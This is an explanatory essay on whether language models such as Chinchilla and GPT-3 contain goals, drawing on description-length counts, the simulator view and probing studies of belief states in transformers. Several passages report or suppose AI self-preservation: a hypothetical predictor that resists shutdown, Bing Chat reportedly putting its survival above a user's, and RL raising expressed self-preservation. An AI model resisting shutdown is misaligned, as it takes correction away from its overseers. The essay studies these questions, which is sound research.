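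Later work has narrowed the result for sound. *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* (2026) applied the same method to a wider range of recordings, including music and animal sounds, using the language models Llama 2 7B and 13B. The models did worse than FLAC, the standard lossless audio format, in nearly every case, and the larger model often did worse than the smaller one. The result for text has changed less. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) still cites a compression rate of around 10% for familiar text, against 33% for gzip, and tries to compress text further with lossy methods, which let a model reword a text as long as it keeps the meaning.

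The last column of the table matters most here, because a receiver without Chinchilla needs its 140 gigabytes of weights before decoding anything. With the weights included, the "compressed" Wikipedia file is 140 times the size of the original. The small network adds only 6.4 megabytes, so its total is easily the smallest. Chinchilla saves 14.7 percentage points over LZMA2, so it would break even on about 950 gigabytes of similar text. Delétang and colleagues found the same trade-off in small networks of various sizes. Each amount of text has a best model size, beyond which extra parameters add more bytes than they save.

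### Three ways to count

The simplest measure of Chinchilla's description length is the size of its raw weights, which is 140 gigabytes, or 1.12 × 10^12 bits. As with any real network, that is tiny compared with the lookup table. Storing the weights as they are may still waste a lot of space. Ordinary compression programs don't help much (gzip reduced the weights of one small network only to 92% of their size), but rounding each weight to 4 bits usually reduces accuracy only slightly and would bring Chinchilla down to 35 gigabytes.

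A second count adds the size of the weights to the size of the whole training corpus when compressed with those weights. This is called a two-part code. DeepMind trained Chinchilla on about 1.4 trillion tokens. If a token averages 4 bytes and the whole corpus compresses at the Wikipedia rate, which are both rough assumptions, the corpus takes up 5.6 terabytes raw and 465 gigabytes compressed. Adding the weights brings the total to 605 gigabytes. LZMA2 would need about 1,290 gigabytes, so at this scale the weights save far more space than they take up.

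The third count uses prequential coding, which leaves out the weights. Sender and receiver start with the same training program and the same untrained network. The sender compresses the first batch of text with that network, poorly. The receiver decodes the batch, both sides train their networks on it, and the sender compresses the second batch with the slightly improved network. By the end, the receiver has both the corpus and the trained model. The length of the description is the size of the training program plus the sum of the log losses on each batch, measured just before training on it. *Towards Optimal Learning of Language Models* (2024) describes this procedure for a language model, with the training code as the first item in the compressed file.

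In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, Blier and Ollivier (2018) measured how much a description's length depends on the way it is counted. Their networks classified images, and the task was to send the correct labels to somebody who already had the images. For the 60,000 handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset, sending the labels without a model takes 199,000 bits. A two-part code with 32-bit weights takes more than 8.6 million, so by that count the network does not compress the labels at all. The prequential code takes 4,100 bits, and its network classifies 99.5% of new digits correctly. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the labels take 166,000 bits without a model, more than 428 million with the two-part code, and 45,300 with the prequential code.

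For Chinchilla the counts come out roughly as follows, if the training program takes up a megabyte (an invented but generous figure):

| What the sender transmits | Approximate size | What the receiver ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| Raw weights | 140 GB | The policy |
| Weights and compressed corpus | 605 GB | The policy and the corpus |
| Training program and prequentially coded corpus | Somewhat over 465 GB | The policy and the corpus |
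| Training program only, to a receiver who has the corpus | 1 MB | The policy |

The third row is uncertain because early batches take more bits to encode than later ones. Its figure is lower than the second row's as long as the average loss during training is less than 0.8 bits per token above the final loss. That is very likely, since loss typically falls steeply at first and then levels off.

### How much of this describes the model

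Most of those 465 gigabytes describe the corpus, including every name and date that no model could have predicted. To isolate the part that describes the policy, Blier and Ollivier take the prequential length and subtract the length of the same data as compressed by the finished model. On a graph of loss during training, the difference is the area between the curve and its final level. They interpret this difference as the information the trained weights contain about the data.

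This is a sensible estimate but not a proof. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, note that both lengths are only upper bounds on Kolmogorov complexities, and subtracting one upper bound from another doesn't give a bound on anything. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, prove that the difference does, on average, bound the description length of the trained weights, but only for networks that fit their training labels almost perfectly. Chinchilla is far from doing so, since at 0.66 bits per character its average loss is still more than 2 bits per token.

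Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, found a way to code the model alone. It works with two networks, a "student" that the receiver will end up with and a better "teacher" that stays with the sender:

1. The student generates a numbered series of candidate texts. Both sides use the same random seed, so they get the same series.
2. The sender picks one of them, by a rule that makes the chosen text statistically equivalent to one from the teacher, and transmits only its number.
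3. Both sides train their copies of the student on that text, and the process starts again.

Each number takes about KL(teacher‖student) bits, so when the two networks nearly agree, the message takes almost no bits, however unpredictable the text is. The receiver gets a good model without getting the original corpus. For models with 100 million parameters and 2 billion training tokens, the prequential code was longer than the raw 32-bit weights, while the new code used ten to a hundred times fewer bits per token than the prequential code.

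Qiu and colleagues arrive at about 1 bit per parameter for language models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, Chinchilla's ratio. At that rate, a model of Chinchilla's size would take less than 9 gigabytes. This estimate extrapolates well beyond the models in the experiments, which had up to a few billion parameters. It may be too high, because the bits per parameter fell as the models grew. Larger models also needed fewer bits in total than smaller ones to reach a given loss, so the number of parameters is a poor guide to how complicated a policy is.

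The method describes the student, which only approximates the original model. Choosing the candidates also takes so long that the researchers calculate the length of the code without producing it. Still, the shortest figure available for a policy like Chinchilla's without access to its corpus is 9 gigabytes, about 400,000 times the size of Shannon's table.

### The corpus in place of a reward

Given the corpus, the training program nearly determines the policy. The policy also depends on things like the random starting weights, the order of the batches, and rounding errors that differ between machines, so Blier and Ollivier have both sides fix a random seed in advance.

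In the 2020 argument that goals are short descriptions, a trained agent's policy is described as a learning algorithm applied to a reward. A predictor's policy has the same form, a training algorithm applied to a corpus, so the corpus plays the role of the reward. Changing the reward or the corpus can change the behaviour even if the algorithm stays the same. Rewarding the agent for losing at chess instead of winning produces a player that tries to get checkmated, and training the predictor on French instead of English produces a model that predicts French.

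But a reward ranks outcomes, and a corpus doesn't. It is a sample of what some source produced, and "continue as this source would" doesn't say that any continuation is better than another for its effects. (Many of the people who wrote the corpus had aims, of course, and their writing reflects them.)

One could object that a shorter file is itself an outcome, so a model trained to compress has compression as its goal. *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (johnswentworth, 2021) seems to support this with a formal result, showing that maximizing expected utility can be restated as minimizing the number of bits needed to describe the world under a particular model of it. The model gives each state x a probability proportional to exp(αu(x)), where u is the utility and α a positive constant, so states with higher utility get shorter codes.

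For example, suppose the model gives probability 1/2 to the maze robot from the first section being at the exit, and divides the other 1/2 equally among the remaining 399 squares. Describing the robot's position then takes 1 bit if it is at the exit and 9.6 bits if it is anywhere else. By walking to the exit, the robot shortens this description by 8.6 bits.

In a review under the post, Leon Lang observes that this reverses the usual way of fitting a model. Training normally adjusts a model to match fixed data, whereas the agent keeps its model fixed and changes the world to match it. Chinchilla was trained in the usual way, by adjusting its 70 billion parameters to fit a corpus that its outputs could not alter. The shared mathematics therefore doesn't make a predictor an agent. They differ in whether the weights or the world change, which a count of bits doesn't measure.

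### The same dispute about a chess program

A goal-seeking system, like a predictor, can lack one obvious description length. The chess program discussed under the 2020 post was based on AlphaZero, DeepMind's system that learned chess by playing against itself. Its description length has three candidates: the 100-byte test for checkmate, the 50,000 bytes of training code and the billion-byte network.

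The 100 bytes specify only the goal. A player also needs the rules and a method for choosing moves, and the shortest method is to search every possible continuation to the end of the game. That program is barely longer than the goal and would play perfectly, but no computer could finish computing its first move. In the example, the 50,000 bytes produce a working player after a year of training, while the billion bytes produce one immediately.

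Under Kolmogorov complexity, the model's shortest description is its training code, and the commenter who raised the example accepted this. But the original question was about the algorithm that runs while the agent acts, which seems to me more important for predicting what the system will do.

Finzi and colleagues treat the same case as a puzzle about information. AlphaZero uses no human games, and its rules and learning algorithm are simple, so by the standard theory its network contains almost no information. Yet the network takes up megabytes and plays better than any human. Their solution is to limit the time. Of all programs P that run within a time limit T, they choose the one that minimizes

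|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length and the second term is the expected length of the data X when P compresses it. This is the two-part code again, but with a deadline. They call the length of the winning program the data's epiplexity, meaning the structure that an observer with that much computing time can extract.

The shortest known description of either model depends on how long it is allowed to run. If AlphaZero has to choose a chess move within a second, the shortest known description is the trained network, with its weights compressed as far as possible. If it has a year, the training code is shorter. Chinchilla's weights and training program are related in the same way, except that its program is useless without the corpus. AlphaZero's program needs no outside data because it generates its own games from the rules.

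If we ignore training time, the goal-seeker has a much shorter description, at 50,000 bytes compared with about 9 gigabytes for a predictor like Chinchilla. This supports the view that goals compress behaviour unusually well, but not the stronger claim that competent policies must have goals, because no known description of Chinchilla contains one, at any of these lengths.

Chinchilla's weights might still contain a goal that nobody has recognized. For the letter generator, comparing lengths was enough to dismiss the proposed goal, because that goal had to include the entire table. But a goal as compact as the checkmate test would take up 800 of the 1.12 trillion bits in Chinchilla's weights. None of the counts above is accurate enough to show a difference that small, so for a model of this size, evidence for or against a goal has to come from the model's behaviour or from inside the network.

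## GPT-3 as a simulator: goals placed in the characters

It is hard to identify a goal in the behaviour of GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Given the opening of a story about a smuggler, it will write out the smuggler's plans, but it will plan the smuggler's arrest just as readily if the story is about the customs officer in pursuit.

*Simulators*, a September 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, proposes that the goals belong to the characters in the text, and that the model generating those characters has none. The essay predates ChatGPT and is about base models.

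### The rule and what it generates

The essay relies on a familiar distinction between the laws of physics and the things they govern. When a student fails an exam, we attribute the failure to the student rather than to the laws of physics, even though those laws governed every stroke of the student's pen and also govern the student in the next seat, who passes.

Conway's Game of Life has the same two levels. The game is a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. One pattern of five live cells, the glider, travels diagonally across an empty grid for ever. Diagonal travel describes the glider but isn't part of the rule, and the same rule leaves a square of four live cells in place.

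With GPT-3, the text so far corresponds to the grid, and the model corresponds to the rule. Each sampled token is one step, and a rollout is the history of a small world made of text. janus calls the model a simulator and the things that appear in its rollouts simulacra. Some simulacra are characters who plan and want things, while others are not agents at all.

In a system like AlphaZero, the trained policy and the player are the same thing, and janus thinks people had come to assume that this is true of AI in general. GPT-3, by contrast, can generate two characters with opposite aims in the same scene, and both disappear when the scene ends. The model may generate the mistake that ruins a villain's plan, because ambitious villains tend to fail in stories. Soon after GPT-3's release, the philosopher David Chalmers compared it to a chameleon that can take the shape of many agents, or an engine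 that can drive them.

janus generalizes this into the prediction orthogonality thesis. As Bereska and Gavves (2023) restate it in *Taming Simulators*, a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents that pursue any objective, with any degree of skill. janus adds that the model's own power limits the skill from above but not from below.

The argument for the thesis starts from an older orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent can combine any level of intelligence with any goal. If one can in principle predict such agents, a good enough predictor will do so, and sampling from its predictions will reproduce their behaviour. Better prediction doesn't necessarily make the simulated agents more capable. A model of chess games has to assign accurate probabilities to beginners' blunders, so as its loss falls, its simulated beginners become more realistic but no better at chess.

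The thesis is only about what prediction allows, so a network could be consistent with it and still have acquired a goal of its own during training. janus sets this possibility aside by limiting the thesis to "inner-aligned" models, meaning trained networks that do what the prediction loss rewards.

### Why a utility function summarizes the data badly

janus grants that one can trivially describe anything as a utility maximizer, but argues that a utility function is a poor compression of GPT's training data, for four reasons:

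1. The people who wrote the data rarely acted optimally for their own goals. They were often irrational, fickle or following habit.
2. Different passages serve aims that conflict with one another.
3. Nobody chose many of the tokens for their effects. The year in a timestamp, for example, just reports a fact.
4. When the next token is uncertain, log loss rewards a spread of probabilities, whereas a utility maximizer has no reason to act more randomly because it knows less.

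The points about imperfect authors and spread-out probabilities are the easier ones to answer. The entropy-regularized agents from the discussion of Shannon's generator randomize and make mistakes, so one could give such an agent an author's goal and adjust how erratic it is. A strict maximizer would not work, because it gives every suboptimal action a probability of zero, and its log loss becomes infinite as soon as an author makes a mistake.

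Conflicting aims are harder to capture in a single utility function. To cover both a prosecutor and a defence lawyer, the function needs a clause for each and a way to recognize which of them is writing. For a whole corpus, it needs a list of authors and their goals, a model of who writes what, and a model of the calendar to predict timestamps. The result is a model of the data that contains many goals, rather than a single goal that compresses the data.

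Data that a utility function compresses badly can still have a short description of another kind. janus's examples are the Mandelbrot set and the Game of Life. The Mandelbrot set is an endlessly intricate shape made up of the complex numbers c for which the values stay bounded when you start from zero and repeatedly square and add c. A program of a few lines can draw it, and none of those lines refers to a future outcome.

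In the Game of Life, a history of 1,000 steps on a grid of 100 by 100 cells contains 10 million cell states. The starting grid takes 10,000 bits, and the rule takes at most 512, one for each way of filling a cell and its eight neighbours. About 10,500 bits are therefore enough to reproduce all 10 million states. Neither the starting grid nor the rule specifies a preferred outcome, even if some patterns on the grid behave like agents.

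These examples show that a short description needn't contain a goal, but GPT-3's parameters take up 350 gigabytes at 2 bytes each, so its description is not short in the same way. Unlike GPT-3, neither example is competent at anything. The analogy therefore shows that the simulator view is coherent, but the case that GPT-3 fits it has to rest on evidence about GPT-3.

### Does the model want to play roles?

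One could instead suppose that the model is an agent whose only goal is to play whatever role the text calls for. The writer Gwern says that anyone who uses GPT for long enough begins to think of it this way. Such a goal would be short to describe and would fit every character the model plays.

janus treats the idea as a hypothesis and asks what it predicts, while noting that Gwern may not have meant it literally. An agent that valued correct predictions should, given the opportunity, do three things: steer towards text that is easy to predict, try to become a better predictor, and resist being shut down, since shutdown would end the predicting. janus expects none of this from GPT, because training only scores predictions of existing text. It never samples the model's outputs, so none of them becomes an action whose consequences earn a score.

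An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose that after a certain phrase, the training text continues with token X 10% of the time and token Y 90% of the time. A fixed formula always follows X and costs nothing to predict, while the text after Y costs 20 bits. If the model gives Y a probability of y, its expected loss is

−0.9 log₂ y − 0.1 log₂(1 − y) + 0.9 × 20.

The last term is 18 bits whatever the model does, because the existing text has already fixed how often Y occurs. The loss is lowest at y = 0.9, the true frequency. Suppose instead that training still scored the model's probabilities for X and Y against the real frequencies, but continued the passage from whichever of the two the model sampled. The last term would become 20y and the loss would be lowest at y ≈ 0.06, so the model would learn to steer the passage into the formula.

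Generative adversarial networks (GANs) are closer to the second arrangement. In a GAN, a generator produces images and a second network classifies images as real or generated. Training rewards the generator when the second network mistakes its images for real ones. janus mentions a GAN that drew hands badly and always drew anime characters in poses that hid them, which it could do because it controlled what the second network was shown. A text generator trained this way might steer conversations away from topics that would expose it, and janus would be willing to call such a generator an agent that wants to role-play accurately.

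GPT does, however, compute information that helps predict tokens after the next one. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* cites ROME, a study of how language models store facts. A model that has just processed "The Eiffel Tower" starts retrieving facts such as the tower's location, although the next word is almost certainly "is". Training encourages this because later positions in the text can use what the network computed at earlier ones. The model therefore prepares for later text, but ordinary training does not encourage it to change that text to make it easier to predict.

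The no-rollout argument seems sound as an argument about incentives, and it removes the main reason to expect an agent that wants to predict or role-play. But it cannot rule out goals that arise by accident, and janus concedes that if GPT did form preferences about consequences, they might well concern something other than predicting text. The argument also stops applying when a predictor's outputs become part of its later training data, because self-fulfilling predictions are then possible.

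Testing a model for such a goal is difficult because predicting a character can produce the same behavior. A discussion of *Steering Behaviour: Testing for (Non-)Myopia in Language Models* considers a prompt that introduces a dialogue in which an AI assistant never says anything offensive. A good predictor will avoid words that would lead to an offensive reply later. Accurately predicting this character is enough to explain the apparent steering, so it is weak evidence that the model has a goal of its own. A comment on *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs* suggests testing so far from the training data that imitation can't explain the result, perhaps by using an invented language.

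A character who fears shutdown will argue against it whether GPT-3 is only simulating the character or there is an agent with its own goals behind it. A character who doesn't mind shutdown is a better test, because an agent behind the character would still have a reason to resist. If GPT-3 is only a simulator, resistance should depend on the prompt.

### Authors as hidden variables

The essay makes almost no claims about what happens inside the network, but *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) claims that a language model predicting a text sometimes infers an approximate, partial representation of the writer's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that this representation then affects what the model generates.

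Andreas sets this out with a simple model of where text comes from. Authors have beliefs B and desires D, form an intention I to communicate something, and produce an utterance U. The corpus contains only the utterances, so a perfect model of it would have the distribution

p(U) = Σ p(B, D) p(I | B, D) p(U | I),

where the sum runs over all possible beliefs, desires and intentions. Partway through a document, the prediction is an average over the authors who might have written the text so far, weighted by how well each one fits.

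If this is roughly right, the description of the policy contains goals, but they are possible values of a hidden variable, and each belongs to some author. The policy as a whole doesn't pursue any of them. When the evidence strongly favours one author, the average can lean so heavily towards that author that the model's behaviour is hard to tell from theirs.

Andreas illustrates the mechanism with a toy experiment. He invented an encyclopedia with three types of author in equal numbers. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. He generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained a small recurrent network on them without author labels.

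Of the articles the network generated, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and the remaining 36% only with an O-type author. A linear classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the initial state to the average for A-type articles, 89% of the output was A-type. The network had therefore learned to track the author's type and could be made to imitate a given type, but its articles as a whole did not express a consistent view about which propositions were true.

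These authors differ in their beliefs and have no aims, so the experiment supports the claim about beliefs more than the one about desires. Andreas also cites earlier work by others on a network trained on 82 million Amazon reviews. The activity of a single unit predicted whether a review was positive or negative with 92% accuracy, and fixing that unit at an extreme value controlled the tone of the reviews the network wrote. A positive or negative tone is closer to an intention, though a very simple one.

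The evidence about goals comes from TruthfulQA, a set of questions chosen because their most common answers on the internet are wrong. With an ordinary prompt, a language model answered about 38% of them truthfully. A prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised this to 58%, and a prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered it to under 20%. Neither prompt contained information about the test questions. The model seems to have adjusted to the kind of author who was answering, but the experiment didn't examine the model's internals. The adjustment was also rough, since 42% of the answers were still wrong with the Professor Smith prompt. Andreas describes the evidence as covering narrow slices of belief and intention.

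His conclusion also differs from janus's in emphasis. He is willing to say that in some contexts a language model has beliefs and goals, in the same sense that a robot's motion planner does. He hopes to build agents by supplying the model with explicit beliefs and goals. janus is more interested in the rule itself, which also generates things that aren't agents.

### Role-play without an actor

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) adapted the simulator view to give philosophers and engineers a way to talk about chatbots without treating them as people. janus later described the paper as a re-presentation of the essay's framework, so the paper isn't independent support for it.

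Shanahan and colleagues suggest describing a chatbot as role-playing a character, so that words like "believes" and "wants" apply only to the character. *Simulators* had resisted the language of role-play because it suggests that someone is playing the role. Shanahan and colleagues keep the language but say that the underlying simulator has no agency, beliefs or goals of its own, "not even simulated versions". A later paper by Shanahan, *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), modestly describes the advantage as being able to use human terms with a degree of impunity.

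The conversation so far usually contains too little text to determine which character a model is portraying. Shanahan and colleagues therefore think of the model as maintaining many possible characters at once and narrowing them down as the conversation proceeds, rather than as an actor who has studied one part. They leave open whether the network explicitly represents these characters, the question Andreas tried to answer with his classifiers.

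Their test for this uses the game of 20 questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, puts a series of yes-or-no questions to it, then gives up and asks for the answer. The chatbot names an object that fits everything it has said. If the user has the same reply generated again, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well. A player who had settled on an object at the start would name the same one each time. (A chatbot that writes its choice down in hidden notes would pass, as the paper points out.)

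This is good evidence against a character fixed in advance. It is weaker evidence against the role-playing agent that janus rejects, because an improvising actor could also wait until the end to choose an object. The case against that agent still needs the no-rollout argument.

Regenerating replies also helps to distinguish kinds of falsehood. If a model is making something up, its answers will vary widely between samples. If it is portraying an honest character but has wrong information in its weights, it should keep giving the same wrong answer. A model that plays a dishonest character may also be consistent, but its lies will depend on the listener. The paper imagines a used-car dealer who lies about a car's age to a buyer who knows only the mileage, and about the mileage to a buyer who knows only the age. Someone who plays both buyers in separate conversations can detect the lies. This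 is useful for the simulator view because it shows that one can study a character's apparent aims through behaviour without first deciding whether the model has any.

### What critics object to

Critics have complained that the simulator view relabels the problem, since saying that GPT-4 was simulating someone who would say a certain thing explains very little about why GPT-4 said it. Defenders reply that the view can be used to make predictions. One can guess how a base model will continue a text by working out which real-world process most probably produced the text and what that process would produce next. Given the first 20 moves of a game by the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, a model that predicts chess games should try to continue as Carlsen would, whereas AlphaZero would play the move it rates as strongest.

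One critic answered that this recipe just restates the training task, and that one could equally predict AlphaZero by looking for the moves most likely to win. This is a fair objection to the view's value as a theory of mechanisms. It is a weaker objection on the question of description length, because a restatement of the task is also a short description of the policy, and because AlphaZero's task is defined by an outcome to bring about, while GPT's is defined by a source to match.

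A more serious complaint is that "simulation" implies too much about what the network does. Some web pages list a hash, a scrambled code that is easy to compute from a text and practically impossible to reverse, followed by the text it came from. The page's author computed the hash from the text, but a model predicting the page in order would have to reverse the hash to predict the text, and simulating the author's mind step by step wouldn't help. Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the same point with pages that give the product of two primes before the primes. Much of good prediction must therefore be ordinary problem-solving that has no counterpart in the process that produced the text.

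Defenders answer that the essay's simulation takes place in the text. The state is the string of tokens, and each step adds a token. This doesn't imply anything about how the network computes each step. This reading is defensible, but Bereska and Gavves go beyond it by adopting a "simulator hypothesis", according to which a sufficiently optimized text predictor will simulate the causal processes underlying the text, including human thought. The hash example counts against that as a general claim, and log loss alone doesn't imply it. The weaker reading is enough to separate the characters' goals from the model's, so giving up the stronger one weakens the view only slightly.

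janus writes in the essay that something able to predict everybody would be more formidable than any one of them. The essay does not support the conclusions, drawn by some readers, that a simulator of human text can never exceed human ability or that making such models larger is safe.

Even if the model has no goal, its output can do harm. janus credits this point to Veedrac's essay *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, in which the dangerous system is a predictive text model. Suppose a user asks such a model for the best way to obtain paperclips, and it replies with a program that would pursue paperclips relentlessly. If the user runs the program, it makes no difference that the model itself had no such goal. One reply to the essay calls it clearly false that agency and optimization power are independent, on any reasonable definition. But the example needs only the weaker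 premise that an effective plan can be dangerous even if the system that wrote it has no goal of its own.

Characters can cause harm more directly. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat reportedly told a user that it would probably choose its own survival over the user's. Shanahan and colleagues attribute this to the many people and fictional machines in the training data that talk that way. They warn that a chatbot playing such a part with access to email or a bank account could do at least as much damage as a person facing a severe threat. They admit that the difference between acting for oneself and playing a character who does so then starts to look "a little moot".

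Although janus accepts Veedrac's point, none of this is a reason to think the simulator view is wrong. Where the goal is located still matters for predicting behaviour. A goal that belonged to the model would carry over from one prompt to the next, whereas a character's goal should disappear when the scene changes, and a different prompt can produce a character with the opposite goal.

It is uncertain how far this view applies to today's assistants, because it was developed for base models and its supporting examples often come from other kinds of model. Shanahan and colleagues restrict their claims to base models but illustrate them with ChatGPT and Bing Chat, and several of Andreas's text samples come from a version of GPT-3 further trained to follow instructions. Shanahan and colleagues say that reinforcement learning may start to break down the distinction between simulator and character.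 They cite experiments in which some forms of reinforcement learning made models more likely to express a desire for self-preservation, though they would still describe the result as role-play. Proponents of the persona selection model go further and hold that post-training mostly selects one of the characters a base model can already portray.

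## Small transformers trained on hidden Markov sources

Andreas describes a language model as a predictor that averages over the authors who might have written a text. This is hard to check on English, because nobody can list the hidden variables behind English or compute the correct average. Both are easy for an artificial source that an experimenter has fully specified. The first sources below also have no goals, so a network that learns to predict them can't be copying any.

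A hidden Markov source has a set of states. At each step it emits a token and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. An observer sees the tokens but not the states. One matrix T(x) for each token x specifies the whole source. The entry in row i, column j is the probability that a source in state i emits x and moves to state j. Shannon's letter generator is a special case in which the state is the last pair of letters, so the observer can see it.

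### One belief update with numbers

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses a small example of a hidden Markov source, which emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. Its three hidden states, "zero", "one" and "random", are named after what the source emits next.

An observer who starts at an unknown point gives each state a probability of 1/3. Suppose the first token is 1:

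- In state "zero" the source never emits a 1, so this possibility drops out.
- In state "one" it always does, and moves to "random". This contributes 1/3 × 1 = 1/3.
- In state "random" it does so half the time, and moves to "zero". This contributes 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6.

The contributions add up to 1/2, which is the probability of seeing a 1. Dividing by it gives 2/3 for "random" and 1/3 for "zero". This distribution over hidden states is the observer's belief state, and the calculation is Bayes' rule. If the row vector η is the old belief state and **1** is a column of ones, the new belief state is

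η′ = ηT(x) / (ηT(x)**1**).

Two more tokens, both 0, are enough to settle where the source is:

| Tokens so far | "zero" | "one" | "random" | Probability that the next token is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A belief state contains more than a prediction of the next token. After 0, 1 the source is certainly in "random", so the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1, just as it is after 1, 0. But if the next token is 0, the one after it depends on the history. After 1, 0, 0 it must be 1, and after 0, 1, 0 it must be 0. A predictor that had merged the two histories because their next-token predictions agreed would have to guess here, and its loss would be 1 bit instead of none.

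### The predicted fractal

The main experiment by Shai and colleagues used a source called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens, one for each state. At each step, the state stays the same with probability 90% and moves to each of the other two with probability 5%. The source then emits the new state's token with probability 85% and each of the other two with probability 7.5%.

The letters never reveal the state for certain, so the belief state keeps changing. One can plot it as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about each state. Each letter maps the whole triangle onto a smaller one that lies towards one corner. Applying these three maps repeatedly produces copies inside copies. The theory therefore predicts, before anyone trains a network, that the possible belief states form a fractal.

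The network was a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, with four layers and a window of 10 tokens. It received only the letters. At each position, a transformer has a list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. This network's list had 64 numbers. The researchers fitted a linear probe, a regression that estimates the three belief probabilities as weighted sums of these numbers. Plotting the probe's estimates for every possible input reproduced the fractal, and their mean squared error was about 0.0004.

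A regression on 64 numbers might produce a convincing picture by accident, so several controls tested for this. A probe fitted on 20% of the inputs worked about as well on the rest. Shuffling the belief states among the inputs made the picture collapse to the centre of the triangle. The fractal also sharpened gradually during training, as the loss fell.

In Mess3, the next-token probabilities determine the belief state, so a network that represented only those probabilities would pass the same test. Results from a second source rule out this possibility. The source repeatedly emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 belief states, many of which predict the same next token. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), but not distances between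 next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). The network had therefore kept distinctions that are useful only for predicting later tokens.

These distinctions appeared only in all the layers taken together, not in the last layer or any other single layer. That makes sense for the last layer, which only has to produce the next-token probabilities. It was not obvious that a transformer would keep the distinctions at all, because it can look back at earlier tokens. A recurrent network carries forward only its internal state, so that state must preserve them for prediction to be optimal. Someone has built a transformer by hand that solves the two-bit task perfectly without representing the belief states linearly, so the task does not require the linear form that ordinary training happens to find.

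### Later tests

The 2024 experiments showed that belief states can be read from the network, but not how the network computes or uses them. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) describes part of the computation for Mess3. Attention adds up one contribution from each past token, giving distant tokens less weight. This produces a fractal in the middle of the network that differs from the belief-state fractal, which appears only in the final output.

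*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) compares outputs instead. On sequences of up to 20 tokens, the training length, the uncertainty in a 2.68-million-parameter transformer's predictions differed from the exact Bayesian answer by 0.000075 bits on average. Another transformer of about the same size, built to compare architectures, was off by 0.049 bits, so the match depends a good deal on the set-up.

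Belief states can also become very large. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) merged the outputs of five small sources into a single stream with a vocabulary of 432 tokens. A joint belief about all five sources takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs take 10. In the trained network, 11 dimensions held 95% of the variation in activations, although nothing in the tokens marked the division into five sources. In a further experiment, some tokens were replaced with random ones, which makes separate beliefs slightly wrong. Networks still learned the 10-dimensional version first and used more dimensions later, as training continued to penalize the errors. At least early in training, they favoured a compact model of the source over a more accurate one.

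All these networks learned their source during training. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead tested six existing language models, the largest with 9 billion parameters, on prompts of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov sources. The researchers designed 30 of these sources for the study, so the models are unlikely to have seen them in training. Probes recovered the belief states with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the source and the model. The researchers also replaced the belief represented at the last 10 positions with one from a different history. The models' predictions changed to match the new belief, while inserting a random belief had no such effect.

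This is better evidence that the representation contributes to the models' predictions, though the models were not ideal predictors. For most sources, the largest model was about as accurate as a predictor that uses only the last three to five letters. Balcells and colleagues chose sources that the models could predict well. They leave open whether the extra information in a belief state affects predictions beyond the next token.

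Ordinary text is a harder test. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had a language model write text while steering it in one of eight directions, chosen by a hidden Markov chain. A small transformer trained on this text tracked the hidden variable only partly, with a best R² of 0.49. A control trained on text in which the direction jumped anywhere, instead of to one of two neighbours, still reached 0.41. Most of the fit therefore seems to come from recognizing the directions in the text, and only a little from learning how the source moves between them.

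### From the next token to longer passages

Log losses add up over a text, so a model that exactly matches the source's next-token probabilities also matches its distribution over whole documents. Real models match only approximately, and small errors might build up until passages no longer resemble the source. Cao and Vempala proved in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (December 2025) that minimizing next-token loss can prevent this under certain conditions.

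Their theorem uses a distinguisher, a small program that reads a real opening followed by k further tokens and outputs 1 if the continuation looks fake. Its advantage is how much more often it outputs 1 for the model's continuations than for the source's own. The proof has four steps:

1. Suppose some distinguisher has advantage α. Multiply the model's probability for every continuation it flags by e^(−α), then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. Applied to successive blocks of k tokens, this lowers the average loss per token by at least α²/4k.
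2. A slightly larger network can carry out this correction.
3. So if the best slightly larger network does not lower the loss by at least ε²/4k, no distinguisher of the permitted size has an advantage above ε.
4. The loss can't fall below zero, so only a limited number of increases in size can bring an improvement that large. A size picked at random from a long enough list will, with probability at least 90%, not be one of them.

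For example, take Shannon's 27 symbols, passages of k = 10 and ε = 0.1. The threshold is then 0.00025 nats per token, and a uniform guess has a loss of 3.3 nats, so at most about 13,200 sizes can be followed by an improvement that large. The procedure picks from a list ten times as long. It doesn't require finding a distinguisher or knowing whether one exists.

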